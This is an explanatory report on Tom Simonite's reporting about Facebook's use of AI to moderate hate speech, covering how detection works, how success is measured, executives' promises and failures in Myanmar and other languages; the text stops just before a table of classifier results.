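# Tom Simonite's reporting on Facebook's use of AI to moderate hate speech

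## What did Tom Simonite report, and how does automated moderation work?

Tom Simonite is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for WIRED magazine. Between 2018 and 2021 he wrote several articles about Facebook's effort to police its social network with machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in examples and applies them to new cases. The general name for such policing is content moderation: deciding which posts break a platform's rules, then removing them, limiting their spread or leaving them up. Users of Facebook and its sister service Instagram post billions of items a day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, and even thousands of reviewers could not read them all. (Facebook's parent company had the same name as the network until October 2021, when it became Meta.)

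Simonite studied natural sciences at Cambridge and science communication at Imperial College London. He wrote and edited technology coverage for New Scientist, then became San Francisco bureau chief of MIT Technology Review. According to Roush (2022) in *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*, he joined WIRED in June 2017 and moved from writing to editing business stories there in July 2022. The Washington Post later hired him as an editor. His WIRED stories include an inside account of how the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google, according to the hiring announcement in Talking Biz News. He edits the Post's technology coverage from San Francisco, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's short biography, *Tom Simonite*.

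Three of Simonite's WIRED articles cover what AI could do for Facebook's moderation and where it fell short. "How Artificial Intelligence Can—and Can't—Fix Facebook" appeared in May 2018, "AI Has Started Cleaning Up Facebook, but Can It Finish?" in December 2018, and "Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close" in October 2021. This report's account of the articles relies on other people's descriptions, which are few.

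The most useful one, H2O's *Internet & Society* (2019), is an open casebook for a spring 2019 course on internet law. It assigned the first article for its analysis of the limits of AI as a way to scale up moderation. The entry ends with a question for students about whether the use of AI affects how we think about a platform's responsibility. Benton (2018), a communications policy institute, had linked to the article without comment in its daily digest of 3 May 2018. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* gave a longer summary of another Simonite article, about a Facebook "red team" that attacks the company's own AI programs to find their weaknesses. According to that summary, people who wanted to post nudity found a new way around Facebook's filters after each fix. These three sources show that specialists noticed the reporting, but they are thin evidence of any wider influence.

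### From upload to decision

The casebook's question about responsibility is hard to answer without knowing what the software does with a post, and where people come in.

Automated systems check every Facebook post in the fraction of a second between the user finishing it and the post appearing. They examine the text and any image together and test them against the company's published rules, the Community Standards. Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, described this process in a 2020 interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Facebook's CTO Is at War With Bad Content*.

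Part of that check is a comparison with known material. If an uploaded video is a copy of one Facebook has already banned, the system can block it immediately. A post that matches nothing on file still has to pass the classifiers, which are machine-learning models that each score how likely the post is to belong to a category such as hate speech or support for terrorism.

What happens next depends on the score. If it indicates a near-certain violation, the system may remove the post without human involvement, and if the violation is less certain, the system sends the post to a human reviewer, as King and Gotimer (2020) explained for the company in *How We Review Content*. Posts with low scores stay up. The company can also leave a doubtful post online but show it to fewer people, according to Rosen (2021) in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. Rosen, then Facebook's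 vice president of integrity, said that the company deliberately sets a high bar for automatic removal. A lower bar would also catch posts by people who describe hate speech they have suffered or quote it to condemn it.

In 2018, Facebook officials said the company's software removed terrorist content automatically only when its confidence was so high that its decision would be more accurate than a human reviewer's. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), a technical and political primer on these systems, found the claim strange, since specialised reviewers would be expected to supply the correct answers. The claim is not necessarily a contradiction, because a model trained on the judgments of many specialists might well be more accurate than one tired reviewer. But nobody outside the company could check because, as Gorwa and his co-authors pointed out, Facebook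 had not disclosed how it audited the tool or what rate of wrongful removals it considered acceptable.

Meta's software ranks posts awaiting human review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. It also routes each post to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*.

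Users' reports enter the same queue, but a person may not review them. Facebook warned in March 2020 that it was short of moderators and would rely more on AI to sort reports. More than three years later, Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that the company was still telling some users it had been unable to review their reports because of high volume. Its automated tools had rated those cases as lower risk. Software can therefore miss a hateful post at upload and then rank a complaint about it too low for human review.

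A decision made at upload can also change later. Schroepfer said that the systems scan old posts again when the company learns something new, for instance after a fact-check, and that readers' comments ("That's terrible") can serve as a signal. Users can usually appeal a removal, and Meta restores posts that it finds it removed wrongly. Every decision by a human reviewer becomes training data for the classifiers. Meta gives this as a reason for steering reviewers away from the reports that used to take up their time, because many of those posts were plainly harmless and ruling on them did little to improve the models.

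In March 2026 Meta announced a shift towards newer AI systems. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described them as tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The outline above still applies, at least officially. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, users can still report and appeal, and people still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

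### Recognising a copy and judging something new

In statements about moderation, "AI" refers to two different techniques, and a lot of confusion about Facebook's success comes from treating them as the same.

Hash matching recognises copies of known images and videos. The system turns each known item into a hash, a short string of data that works as a fingerprint, and compares the fingerprint of each new upload with a stored list. Cryptographic hashes would be nearly useless here, because changing the colour of a single pixel produces an entirely different string. Platforms therefore prefer perceptual hashing, which bases the fingerprint on features a person would notice, such as the corners and shapes in a picture or the pattern of frequencies in a recording. A small edit then changes the fingerprint only slightly, and the system can still find the copy. Because of this tolerance, someone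 could doctor a banned image until its fingerprint matches that of a harmless one, such as a company logo, and so trick the system into flagging the logo.

The best-known test of hash matching came in March 2019, when a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Users tried to upload versions of the video at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours. Facebook automatically blocked about 1.2 million of these uploads, but around 300,000 got past this first barrier. It added the fingerprints of some 800 different versions to a database that it shares with Google, Twitter and Microsoft. Gorwa and his co-authors noticed that the automatic blocking was a change in practice. When Facebook announced the shared database in 2016, it had insisted that a match would lead to further review, not automatic blocking.

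Classification deals with posts that nobody has seen before. Early systems used a list of forbidden words, but users learned to misspell them, and crude filters flagged harmless words such as "association" because they contain a swear word. Modern classifiers learn from labelled examples instead. People mark thousands of posts as hateful or not hateful, and the training process finds statistical features that distinguish the two groups. The simplest classifiers treat a post as a bag of words and ignore their order. Better ones represent each word by the words that usually appear near it, so that words with similar meanings have similar representations. Both kinds estimate whether a post is hateful, using the definition of hate speech that the labellers applied.

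Matching misidentifies content less often because a person has already judged the original. It can still lead to errors when the purpose or context of a post matters. Facebook has traditionally allowed terrorist imagery in news reports and in posts that condemn the group concerned, but a picture has the same fingerprint whoever posts it.

The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued in 2020 that the overwhelming majority of what platforms detected automatically was copies of posts that a human moderator had already reviewed, an argument Barnes (2022) takes up in *Online Extremism, AI, and (Human) Content Moderation*. "This is automation, but it is hardly AI," Gillespie wrote, and he called the platforms' statistics deliberately misleading. It is hard to prove from outside that the platforms meant to mislead, but his narrower point stands, because a total that mixes copies with new finds cannot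 show how good the classifiers are. This problem probably matters less for hate speech in written posts, where people can express the same contempt in many different words, than for terrorist videos.

### Why nudity came before hate speech

Facebook's classifiers worked well on images before they worked well on text. Schroepfer dated the turning point to 2012, when a neural network (a model loosely inspired by the brain) trained on labelled photographs recognised the contents of images better than any earlier program. Facebook began using AI to detect nudity and illegal goods in images in 2015. By 2016, its systems were flagging more offensive photos than its users were.

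Schroepfer said nudity was the easiest category because a model can identify a naked person without understanding language or culture. Violence was harder. Detecting hate speech requires understanding the language and often what was happening at the time. He gave the example of telling someone you wish they had been in the mosque, which would probably have meant nothing a week before the Christchurch attack but could be vicious a week after it. Facebook had also usually trained a separate hate speech model for each language, whereas a naked body looks much the same in every country.

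Recognizing nudity is easier than judging how harmful it is. Schultz (2018), in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, called the company's nudity filters very effective, then asked readers to imagine that a man had posted the naked picture to take revenge on a former partner. Facebook would treat that post as far more harmful because of context the picture doesn't show. Hate speech usually depends on context too. IEEE Spectrum illustrated its interview with a meme that combined a photograph of a cemetery with a line of text, each harmless without the other. By 2020 Facebook was running models that analyzed image and text together to catch such cases.

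### Four ways to keep score

Disputes about whether any of this works tend to turn on four measures.

- **Proactive rate** is the share of the posts the company acted on that it found before a user reported them.
- **Prevalence** is the estimated share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content.
- **Recall** is the share of all existing rule-breaking posts that the system catches.
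- **Precision** is the share of the posts the system flags or removes that really do break the rules.

These four measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts in a week. The company removes 100 posts, 95 of them before anyone complains, and 90 of the 100 turn out to be hateful. Its proactive rate is 95% and its precision is 90%, but its recall is only 9%. If the hateful posts drew 2,000 of the site's 10 million views, prevalence is 0.02%. If one of the missed posts then draws another 8,000 views, prevalence rises to about 0.1%, while the other three figures stay the same.

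The proactive rate is the easiest of the four to misread because it leaves out posts that neither the software nor any user caught. Meta's *Proactive rate* acknowledges this and gives an example relevant to Gillespie's complaint. If spammers put out 10 million posts with the same malicious link and the system recognises the link, the rate goes up even though detection has not improved.

Facebook prefers prevalence, which it estimates by sampling views and having reviewers label the content seen. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one, and Schultz defended this by arguing that harm depends on how many people see the content. The estimate's accuracy depends on the labels. When Meta improved its reviewers' training in late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes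 the apparent increase to the new labelling. A site-wide average can also hide much higher prevalence in a particular country or language.

*Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in languages with little training data, recommends that regulators require both recall and precision, two measures from computer science. Accuracy alone is not enough, because if one post in a thousand is hateful, a program that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. Precision is easier to estimate than recall, since the company can recheck a sample of the posts it removed, and Meta has recently begun to publish a figure for it. Estimating recall requires searching for hateful posts that the system missed.

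Lowering the score at which a given classifier removes posts catches more hate speech, but also removes more posts that only resemble it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested automated detection on tweets and found no good setting in any of the languages it covered. Full automation either removed large amounts of harmless material or let a substantial share of the hate speech through. The tweets wrongly flagged were mainly crude or aggressive ones that didn't attack a protected group.

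## What did Facebook's executives promise?

Each of Simonite's 2018 articles came out the month after Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, made a public prediction about AI and moderation. In April he said the technology would need five to ten years, and in November he set a target for the end of 2019. Schroepfer, who was in charge of building the systems, described them more cautiously to reporters in 2019 and 2020.

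### Five to ten years

Zuckerberg testified before two Senate committees on 10 April 2018, mainly because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator John Thune asked him how Facebook told hate speech from legitimate political argument, especially when it relied on AI. According to the printed record of the hearing, Zuckerberg was hopeful that "over a 5- to 10-year period" (by sometime between April 2023 and April 2028), Facebook would develop AI tools that could handle some of the linguistic nuances and flag posts more accurately. For now, he said, "we are just not there on that", and the error rate was higher than he was happy with.

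This forecast was fairly modest. It covered only some of the nuances, and it was about flagging posts, without saying who would decide what happened to them. Other accounts of it were bolder. Cade Metz and Mike Isaac wrote in a 2019 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that he had promised tools to detect and remove hate speech. IEEE Spectrum wrote that he predicted AI would spot bullying and hate speech and "put an immediate end to them". Flagging and removal are quite different promises. Other platforms had told Robyn Caplan, a researcher at the think tank Data & Society, that AI could help flag posts "but cannot be trusted to do removal", she said in a Washington Post report republished by NDTV.

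Zuckerberg encouraged the bolder reading. Later in the Senate hearing he said that, over the long term, AI tools would be "the scalable way to identify and root out most of this harmful content". The next day he told a House committee that automation would bring faster responses and "more accurate enforcement of the policies", according to the preliminary transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2018). Representative Gus Bilirakis asked when this would happen, but his time ran out before Zuckerberg answered.

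Zuckerberg supported this optimism by citing Facebook's handling of terrorist propaganda. He told the Senate that AI flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaida content *that Facebook took down* before any person saw it. In the House he said the systems could identify and take down 99% of such content *on Facebook*. The Senate figure is a proactive rate, while the House figure would be recall, a much stronger claim. He may have misspoken, but the Senate version was disputed too. Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* (2018) reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that monitors terrorist groups online, challenged it and said it still regularly found extremist content on the site. The Senate figure and the nonprofit's account could both be true, since the 99% leaves out posts that nobody caught.

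### The end of 2019

On 15 November 2018 Zuckerberg published a note called "A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement". The Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released a copy that someone at Facebook had pasted into an email. Zuckerberg wrote that the company was following a three-year roadmap and expected that by the end of 2019 it would have trained its systems to "proactively detect the vast majority of problematic content".

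He didn't put a number on "vast majority" or define "problematic content". Alyse Stanley, who covered the note for the Daily Dot, took the target to include fake accounts, self-harm and hate. If fake accounts count, they could far outnumber everything else, since Facebook had removed more than 1.5 billion of them in the previous two quarters. A system could then detect the vast majority of problematic content while missing most of the hate speech.

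The target is a share of all the problematic content that exists. The note's figures for progress (96% for nudity, 52% for hate speech) are proactive rates, so no one could tell from them whether the company had met the target.

Zuckerberg cautioned in the note that the best AI was "still not sufficient to handle these challenges on its own" and that the company would never be perfect. In a press call the same day, transcribed by Facebook (2018), he said the software could remove spam and nudity automatically but generally passed hate speech and bullying to staff. He compared harmful posts to crime in a city, which people expect to fall but not to disappear. Rosen said on the call that the proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 24% to 52%, and that "people will always be part of this work".

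So "detect" in the 2019 target probably meant finding posts for people to judge. If so, the target fits the forecast Zuckerberg gave the Senate seven months earlier, since software can learn to find suspicious posts well before it can be trusted to judge them.

### Schroepfer's promises and concessions

Metz and Isaac interviewed Schroepfer three times in the spring of 2019, soon after the Christchurch attack. Facebook had taken about an hour to remove the gunman's live video. "We can do a much, much better job of catching this," Schroepfer said, and he did not want to have the same conversation in six months. This is the closest he came to setting a deadline, and it concerned violent video rather than hate speech.

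He also said the systems failed because the gunman had filmed from his own point of view, as in a computer game. Facebook had built its violence detectors from existing images, such as people kicking cats or swinging baseball bats at each other, and those images included nothing like the gunman's video.

In two of the three interviews, Schroepfer began by saying that AI could be the solution. After some prodding, he acknowledged that AI alone could not solve Facebook's problems. He believed there was "an endgame", but not one where "everything's solved", and he said bad posts were "never going to go to zero".

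In mid-2020 he told IEEE Spectrum that AI had found 88.8% of the hate speech Facebook removed in the first quarter, up from 80.2% in the quarter before. But he did not expect a fully automated system "anytime soon", and the company was not aiming to reduce its 35,000 moderation and safety staff. He hoped for a set of tools that would let Facebook do "a good enough job".

The figure had risen from a little under a quarter in 2017 to about 95% by that November, according to Schroepfer (2020), in *Where AI fits in the battle against hate speech*. He wrote that the solutions would need human expertise as well as technology. "I'm not naive about this," he told reporters the same day, as quoted by Kahn (2020), in *Facebook’s A.I. is getting better at finding malicious content*. He said technology could find content that broke the rules and help the company act on it quickly, but could not determine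 what the rules should be.

Schroepfer was more careful than Zuckerberg. He never said in these statements when AI would understand hate speech, and his post made clear that the 95% was a share of what Facebook had taken down. The press usually left out that qualification. Metz and Isaac reported that Facebook caught 51% of the hate speech "on the site" (65% by the company's later count), and Kahn wrote that its systems could flag more than 94% of the hate speech on its sites. Readers of either article would reasonably have thought Facebook was much closer to keeping Zuckerberg's promises than its figures could show.

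### Too many posts, too few people

The company's main argument for AI was Facebook's size. Zuckerberg told the House that "no amount of people that we can hire will be enough" to review all the content. Gephardt Daily's *Zuckerberg*, a news story about opioid sales on the site, quotes him as saying that people shared tens of billions of items a day and that even 20,000 reviewers couldn't look at everything.

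The arithmetic supports him. If 20,000 people split 10 billion items a day, the low end of his figure, each would have to check 500,000, or about 17 a second for an eight-hour shift. Facebook's staff reviewed a little over two million items a day in late 2018, roughly one in 5,000. Even some sceptics accepted this part of the case. Florian Schaub, who studies information at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that Facebook would have to rely on AI for flagging because it could not hire enough people to monitor every post.

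For most of its history, Facebook reviewed only the posts that users reported. Zuckerberg pointed out in his note that this method misses posts nobody reports and cannot remove a post before anyone sees it. To check everything at upload, Facebook needs software.

It doesn't follow that the software will be accurate, and scale actually makes accuracy harder to live with. Suppose a system scans those 10 billion items and wrongly flags just one harmless item in 10,000. That is a million false alarms a day, enough to take up about half of the reviewers' capacity in 2018. Zuckerberg saw the same problem with human errors. His reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten for some types of content, he wrote, and even one in 100 would still mean a very large number of mistakes. (At two million reviews a day, it would mean 20,000.)

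Facebook also argued that automation would improve accuracy because computers are more consistent than people at repetitive tasks. Rosen said on the press call that this would reduce mistaken removals. That is plausible, since an error rate above 10% seems possible to beat. But a classifier that has learned to treat a reclaimed slur as an attack will make that mistake every time, whereas a group of reviewers would at least disagree with each other. To show that automation would improve accuracy, Facebook needed to publish error rates for software and reviewers on the same posts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought what Zuckerberg described was possible, but told Scientific American that he couldn't say whether Facebook would achieve the required accuracy because it had not published its methods and results.

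In BuzzFeed News' *Why Facebook Will Never Fully Solve Its Problems With AI*, Cornell AI professor Bart Selman argued that Facebook needed near-complete automation because it had pursued rapid growth, and that it would probably have avoided the core problems if it had stayed a more manageable size. His point about responsibility is fair, but it offered little practical help to a company that already had two billion users, and Selman admitted that investors might not have supported a smaller one.

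### The early objections and Facebook's answers

Most of the objections appeared within days of the April hearings. The most fundamental was that people disagree about what hate speech is, so a machine has no settled definition to learn. Mevan Babakar, who ran automated fact checking at the British charity Full Fact, asked in Quartz who would make these choices. *Zuckerberg's New Hate Speech Plan* (Douek, 2018) argues that defining hate speech always involves a value judgment, and that using AI only moves that judgment to when engineers design the system. It adds that removing posts before anyone sees them makes the judgment harder to challenge, because the public never learns what was removed.

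Zuckerberg largely conceded the point. When Senator Ben Sasse pressed him to define hate speech, he called it a really hard question and said America needed to work out the principles it wanted its companies to follow. In November he announced an independent body to hear appeals, and said Facebook shouldn't be making so many important decisions about speech on its own. He also gave a partial answer in his note, saying that the vast majority of Facebook's mistakes came from misapplying its policies rather than from disagreement over what the policies should be. If that is right, software could still do a lot of good by applying a disputed rule correctly. The objection would then apply mostly to Facebook's authority to write the rule, but it would remain a technical problem too, because people who disagree about hate speech will also label the training examples differently.

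A second difficulty was the shortage of those labelled examples. Quartz gave the example of Perspective, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Perspective rated "garbage truck" 78% toxic and "race war now" only 24%. Jigsaw blamed such failures on a lack of labelled data.

Schroepfer agreed that this was a limit, since a team can build a system only as fast as it can assemble the examples, and has to start again when the problem changes. His answer was self-supervised learning, in which the computer creates its own training examples by hiding words in sentences from the web, then learns to predict them. This lets it learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text. Facebook had also begun to use a single hate speech model for 40 languages. He told IEEE Spectrum that early versions did worse than every single-language model, but that the newer one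 matched the English model and did far better in languages with little data.

This was the company's most substantial reply, because it described a method that other researchers could test. The method still required human labellers, since a model that predicts missing words learns a good deal about language but not which posts Facebook bans. Schroepfer gave no figures for individual languages.

Other critics thought "AI" had become an answer to everything. The Washington Post counted about 23 times that Zuckerberg mentioned it in the Senate hearing, in connection with fake news, hate speech, discriminatory ads and terrorist propaganda. BuzzFeed News called this "AI solutionism". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech, told the Post that AI wouldn't solve Facebook's problems but would solve Zuckerberg's, by "getting someone else to take responsibility".

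Facebook did not immediately respond to BuzzFeed's request for comment, but Zuckerberg had already addressed part of the criticism in his answer to Thune, when he said that some problems suit AI better than others and that hate speech was among the hardest. Schroepfer later drew similar distinctions between nudity, violence and hate speech. The criticism is therefore unfair to what the two men said about hate speech, but it fits the looser promise to root out "most of this harmful content", which lumped together problems with little in common. Finding a fake account, for instance, means spotting suspicious behaviour, and the account's posts may be acceptable.

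Experts also disagreed about the timetable. Babakar thought five to ten years was realistic for some of the nuances, but not all. Delip Rao, who worked on language technology and had co-founded a competition to detect fake news, told Quartz that he highly doubted that estimate. Selman thought the necessary ethical reasoning was at least 20 to 30 years away. Like Zuckerberg's, these estimates were informed guesses.

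Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, was more worried about the years in between, when Facebook could answer every complaint with "We are working on it". Myanmar showed the harm such a delay could do. At the Senate hearing, Patrick Leahy held up a post calling for the death of a Muslim journalist. He said Facebook's detection systems had missed it and the company had removed it only after repeated attempts and the involvement of civil society groups. Zuckerberg replied that Facebook was hiring dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers and working with local groups to identify the people spreading hate. By November he was admitting that Facebook had been "too slow to get started here" and promising at least 100 Burmese language experts by the end of the year. He also reported that Facebook had found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% in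 late 2017.

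## Why are language and context hard for the systems?

Hate speech rules forbid attacks on groups of people, but the words of a post often don't show whether it is an attack. Someone who posts "These people are animals" about refugees is attacking them. A refugee might post the same sentence to show what a neighbour shouted at her, and a football fan might post it to praise his team's defenders. The meaning of a slur also depends on who uses it. It is an insult from an outsider, but members of the group sometimes reclaim it by using it about themselves, jokingly or with pride.

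People tell these cases apart by knowing who is speaking, to whom, and what happened beforehand. A classifier that receives only the post has to rely on clues in the wording, such as quotation marks or "he told me", and many posts contain no such clues.

Only one of the six factors in the United Nations' Rabat Plan of Action, a guide to when the law may restrict speech, is fully contained in a post. That factor is the content and form of the speech. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) lists the others as the political and social context, the speaker's influence, the speaker's intent, how far the speech spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. Facebook knows an account's history and how many people have seen a post, and could give its software that information, but it would still have to guess at the speaker's intent.

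### Chickpeas and armchairs

Even finding a slur is difficult in Burmese. *Kalar* is a common term of abuse for Muslims in Myanmar, but its root refers to the Indian subcontinent, or sometimes to foreign things in general, so it also occurs in everyday words such as *kalar-pe* (chickpeas) and *kalar-tain* (armchair). Khan and Taylor report in *Facebook in Myanmar* that Facebook banned the term in 2017, then lifted the ban when it realised it was censoring unrelated posts.

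A keyword filter that looks for the Burmese slur *kalar* will also delete posts about chickpeas and armchairs, because the Burmese words for both contain it. The filter can't look for *kalar* as a separate word, because Burmese writers don't usually put spaces between words. A list of exceptions would prevent these mistakes, but the filter would still treat an insult and a complaint about the insult in the same way. It would also miss "Just feed them to the pigs", a comment quoted in Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), because none of those words is a slur.

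Given enough Burmese examples, a trained classifier would probably get the recipe right, because the words around the root are about food. But it would make different mistakes. If most of the training posts containing *kalar* were attacks, it might give a high score to a post by a Muslim objecting to the word. It might also score the comment about pigs as violent, but it couldn't tell whether "them" meant people or kitchen scraps without the picture or post above the comment.

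Both methods also depend on how computers store the text. Unicode, the international standard, assigns a number to each character. In 2018 most Facebook users in Myanmar wrote in Zawgyi, an incompatible system that uses many of the same numbers for different characters. Phrases that look identical on screen can therefore be stored as different sequences of numbers. A filter built for one encoding can miss a phrase in the other, and text in the other may be close to gibberish for a classifier trained on only one. Software can convert between the two, but it must first identify which one the writer used, and a short comment contains little evidence of that. A company official acknowledged to Reuters that its systems had trouble with Burmese script, which made slurs harder to identify.

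### Myanmar, from 2014 to 2026

These technical problems would have mattered less if Facebook had employed enough people who could read Burmese. In 2014 it had one such reviewer, a contractor in Dublin. By 2015 it had around four, for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. Reviewers in Manila also handled posts from Myanmar, but they spoke English. One of them told Reuters that when a hate speech case came up, "we would say, 'I don't know the language'". By June 2018 a contractor's office in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing content from Myanmar, or one for every 300,000 users.

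Former reviewers said they worked through a queue of posts, most of them reported by users, rather than searching for hate speech themselves. This left people in Myanmar to report it, but Facebook didn't translate its reporting tools into Burmese until May 2018, according to Khan and Taylor.

Human review could lose context too. Activists complained about a post with a photograph of an aid worker and a comment calling him "a traitor to the nation". Facebook replied that the photo did not break its rules. It took six weeks of complaints before an employee explained that the user had reported the photo, not the comment above it.

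In 2018 Zuckerberg told an interviewer that Facebook's systems had detected and removed inflammatory messages in Myanmar the previous September. Six local groups wrote back, "We believe your system, in this case, was us", and he apologised. That August Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, or other Muslims. Some had been online for six years. By then about 700,000 Rohingya had fled a military crackdown. Researchers and activists had been warning the company since 2013. Facebook product manager Sara Su wrote in August 2018 that the company had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate" (Laursen, 2018, *Facebook Admits Being Too Slow In Dealing With Its Myanmar Violence Role*). Zuckerberg made a similar admission three months later.

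Facebook then hired more Burmese speakers and invested in Burmese-language technology. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested the result by submitting eight Burmese-language advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya from a UN report. Facebook approved all eight. The group withdrew them before they ran, according to Associated Press' *'Kill more': Facebook fails to detect hate against Rohingya*. Global Witness called Facebook's ability to detect Burmese hate speech "abysmally poor", quoted in The Diplomat's *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims* (2022).

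Eight advertisements are a small sample, and advertisements go through a different review process from ordinary posts. But Meta says it holds advertisements to a stricter standard, and its review failed on easy cases. Global Witness had chosen explicit calls for violence, with no coded language, jokes or reclaimed slurs.

Language wasn't the only problem, though. Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board* (2023) reports similar tests in other countries. Facebook accepted all 12 hateful advertisements in Amharic for Ethiopia and all ten in Swahili for Kenya. It first rejected the ten in English for Kenya because of their grammar and profanity, then accepted them once the group had fixed both. In the United States, it approved 90% of the English advertisements containing death threats against election workers and 60% of the Spanish ones. Global Witness concluded that Meta put more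 effort into moderation in the United States, where it rejected at least some advertisements in each test. That may be right, but the American advertisements contained threats and election falsehoods rather than ethnic hatred, so the tests are only roughly comparable. Meta replied that it can also review advertisements after they go live.

Human Rights Myanmar ran a longer test on ordinary posts between August 2025 and July 2026. Its researchers found 232 public Facebook posts that they judged serious enough for international law to permit or require restrictions. They watched each post for a month, used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar to report those still online, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

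After the first month, 132 of the 232 posts (57%) had disappeared. Facebook removed only three of the remaining 100 in response to the reports. It rejected 89 reports and never answered the other eight. It removed another 13 posts after appeals, which left 84 (36% of the original 232) online. Most report rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most appeal rejections came after exactly 156 hours. The researchers suspected that Facebook was closing some cases automatically when they reached a deadline, though they said batch processing could also explain the pattern.

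The 57% does not measure recall. Some users may have deleted their own posts, which would make Facebook look better than it was, while any posts Facebook blocked at upload never entered the sample, which would make it look worse. The sample also wasn't random. The results for reports are more reliable because the researchers submitted the reports themselves and recorded Facebook's answers.

Three-quarters of the posts contained slurs or mockery of a group's identity, and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or a threat. Only 1% called for imminent physical harm, partly because the researchers immediately reported the most dangerous posts and excluded them. A system that looks mainly for violent words would miss most of this material.

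### Borrowing from other languages

Labelling enough examples in every language would take a lot of time and money. The main technical shortcut is cross-lingual transfer, which means training a model on examples in one language and applying it to others.

The model first goes through the self-supervised learning that Schroepfer described, using text in many languages, so that words with similar meanings end up with similar representations even across languages. Engineers then train it on labelled hate speech, mostly in languages that have plenty of it. If the representations of "vermin" and its Spanish equivalent are close, a model that has learned to flag "these people are vermin" will tend to flag the Spanish version too, even without labelled examples in Spanish. When engineers do have a few local examples, these improve the model more because it has already learned some of the language's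 patterns.

Transfer is weakest for low-resource languages, where it would be most useful. These languages have little digitised or labelled text, so the model has less to learn from in the first step and matches their words to those of other languages less precisely. Multilingual models also tend to break words from these languages into many small fragments, because bigger languages dominate the vocabulary.

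Some knowledge can't be transferred from English, such as the fact that *kalar* is a slur. "Bengali" is a neutral word in English, but many people in Myanmar use it for the Rohingya to imply that they are foreigners. Reuters found a post that called "the Bengalis" non-human. A model trained on English might well catch that, since "non-human" is an insult anywhere, but it would be more likely to miss a polite post suggesting that the Bengalis go home.

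### What the Facebook Papers showed

In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal Facebook documents now known as the Facebook Papers. According to one, the algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic misclassified content 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa. Lien and Vishwanath's *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* takes this figure from Simonite's October 2021 article. The figure presumably means that 77% of the posts the software flagged were innocent, not that it misclassified 77% of all posts.

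In one case, a broadcaster criticised a cleric in Egyptian Arabic, and the software flagged the posts as promoting terrorism. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, but its dialects differ greatly, and a model's training data can include plenty of Arabic text but very little from Egypt or Morocco. The gaps were wider in India, where Facebook's moderation software supported only four of the country's 22 official languages in 2019.

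Another leaked document showed that Facebook used machine translation to turn borderline posts into English, so that reviewers who could not read the original could rule on them. This was risky. In 2018 the site's own translation feature had rendered a Burmese post that said "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar" as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." (Facebook told Reuters at the time that it used a different system to detect hate speech.)

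Lien and Vishwanath tested the effect of translation in a study published in February 2025. They took four Mandarin phrases from the leaked document, along with the English translations that Facebook had obtained from Google Translate. One translation turned a phrase meaning "you go die" into "Monkey". They showed the originals to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and the translations to English speakers in the United States, mixed with five harmless sentences, and asked whether each item broke a platform's rules. They excluded people who objected to two or more of the harmless sentences, which left 88 Mandarin speakers and 175 English speakers.

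The two groups differed significantly on three of the four phrases. Mandarin speakers objected more often to the originals of "Monkey" and "thief", while English speakers objected more often to "Die loyal fans". So translation could lead reviewers to leave up an insult or remove something native speakers would accept.

The study is small, and its design can't separate bad translation from cultural difference, since Americans and Taiwanese might disagree about an insult even if both understood it perfectly. The researchers could have told the two apart by showing a third group the accurate English versions they had written, but no one in the survey saw those. Still, it's hard to see how a reviewer shown only "Monkey" could know that the original meant "you go die".

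### A day on Twitter

No outside researcher has been able to run a large test of this kind on Facebook. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, first released in April 2026, is the closest substitute. It concerns Twitter, which then gave researchers much better access to its data. From all 375 million public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, the researchers sampled 540,000 across eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Three native speakers labelled each tweet in the sample as hateful, offensive or neutral.

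Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed hateful tweets barely more often than harmless ones, though it was far more likely to remove scams and adult content. These figures show what Twitter chose to enforce and are little evidence of what software can detect.

The researchers ran publicly available classifiers on the same tweets and scored them by average precision, which summarises a model's precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect model. The table compares the best classifier's score in each language with how well the human labellers agreed (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement).

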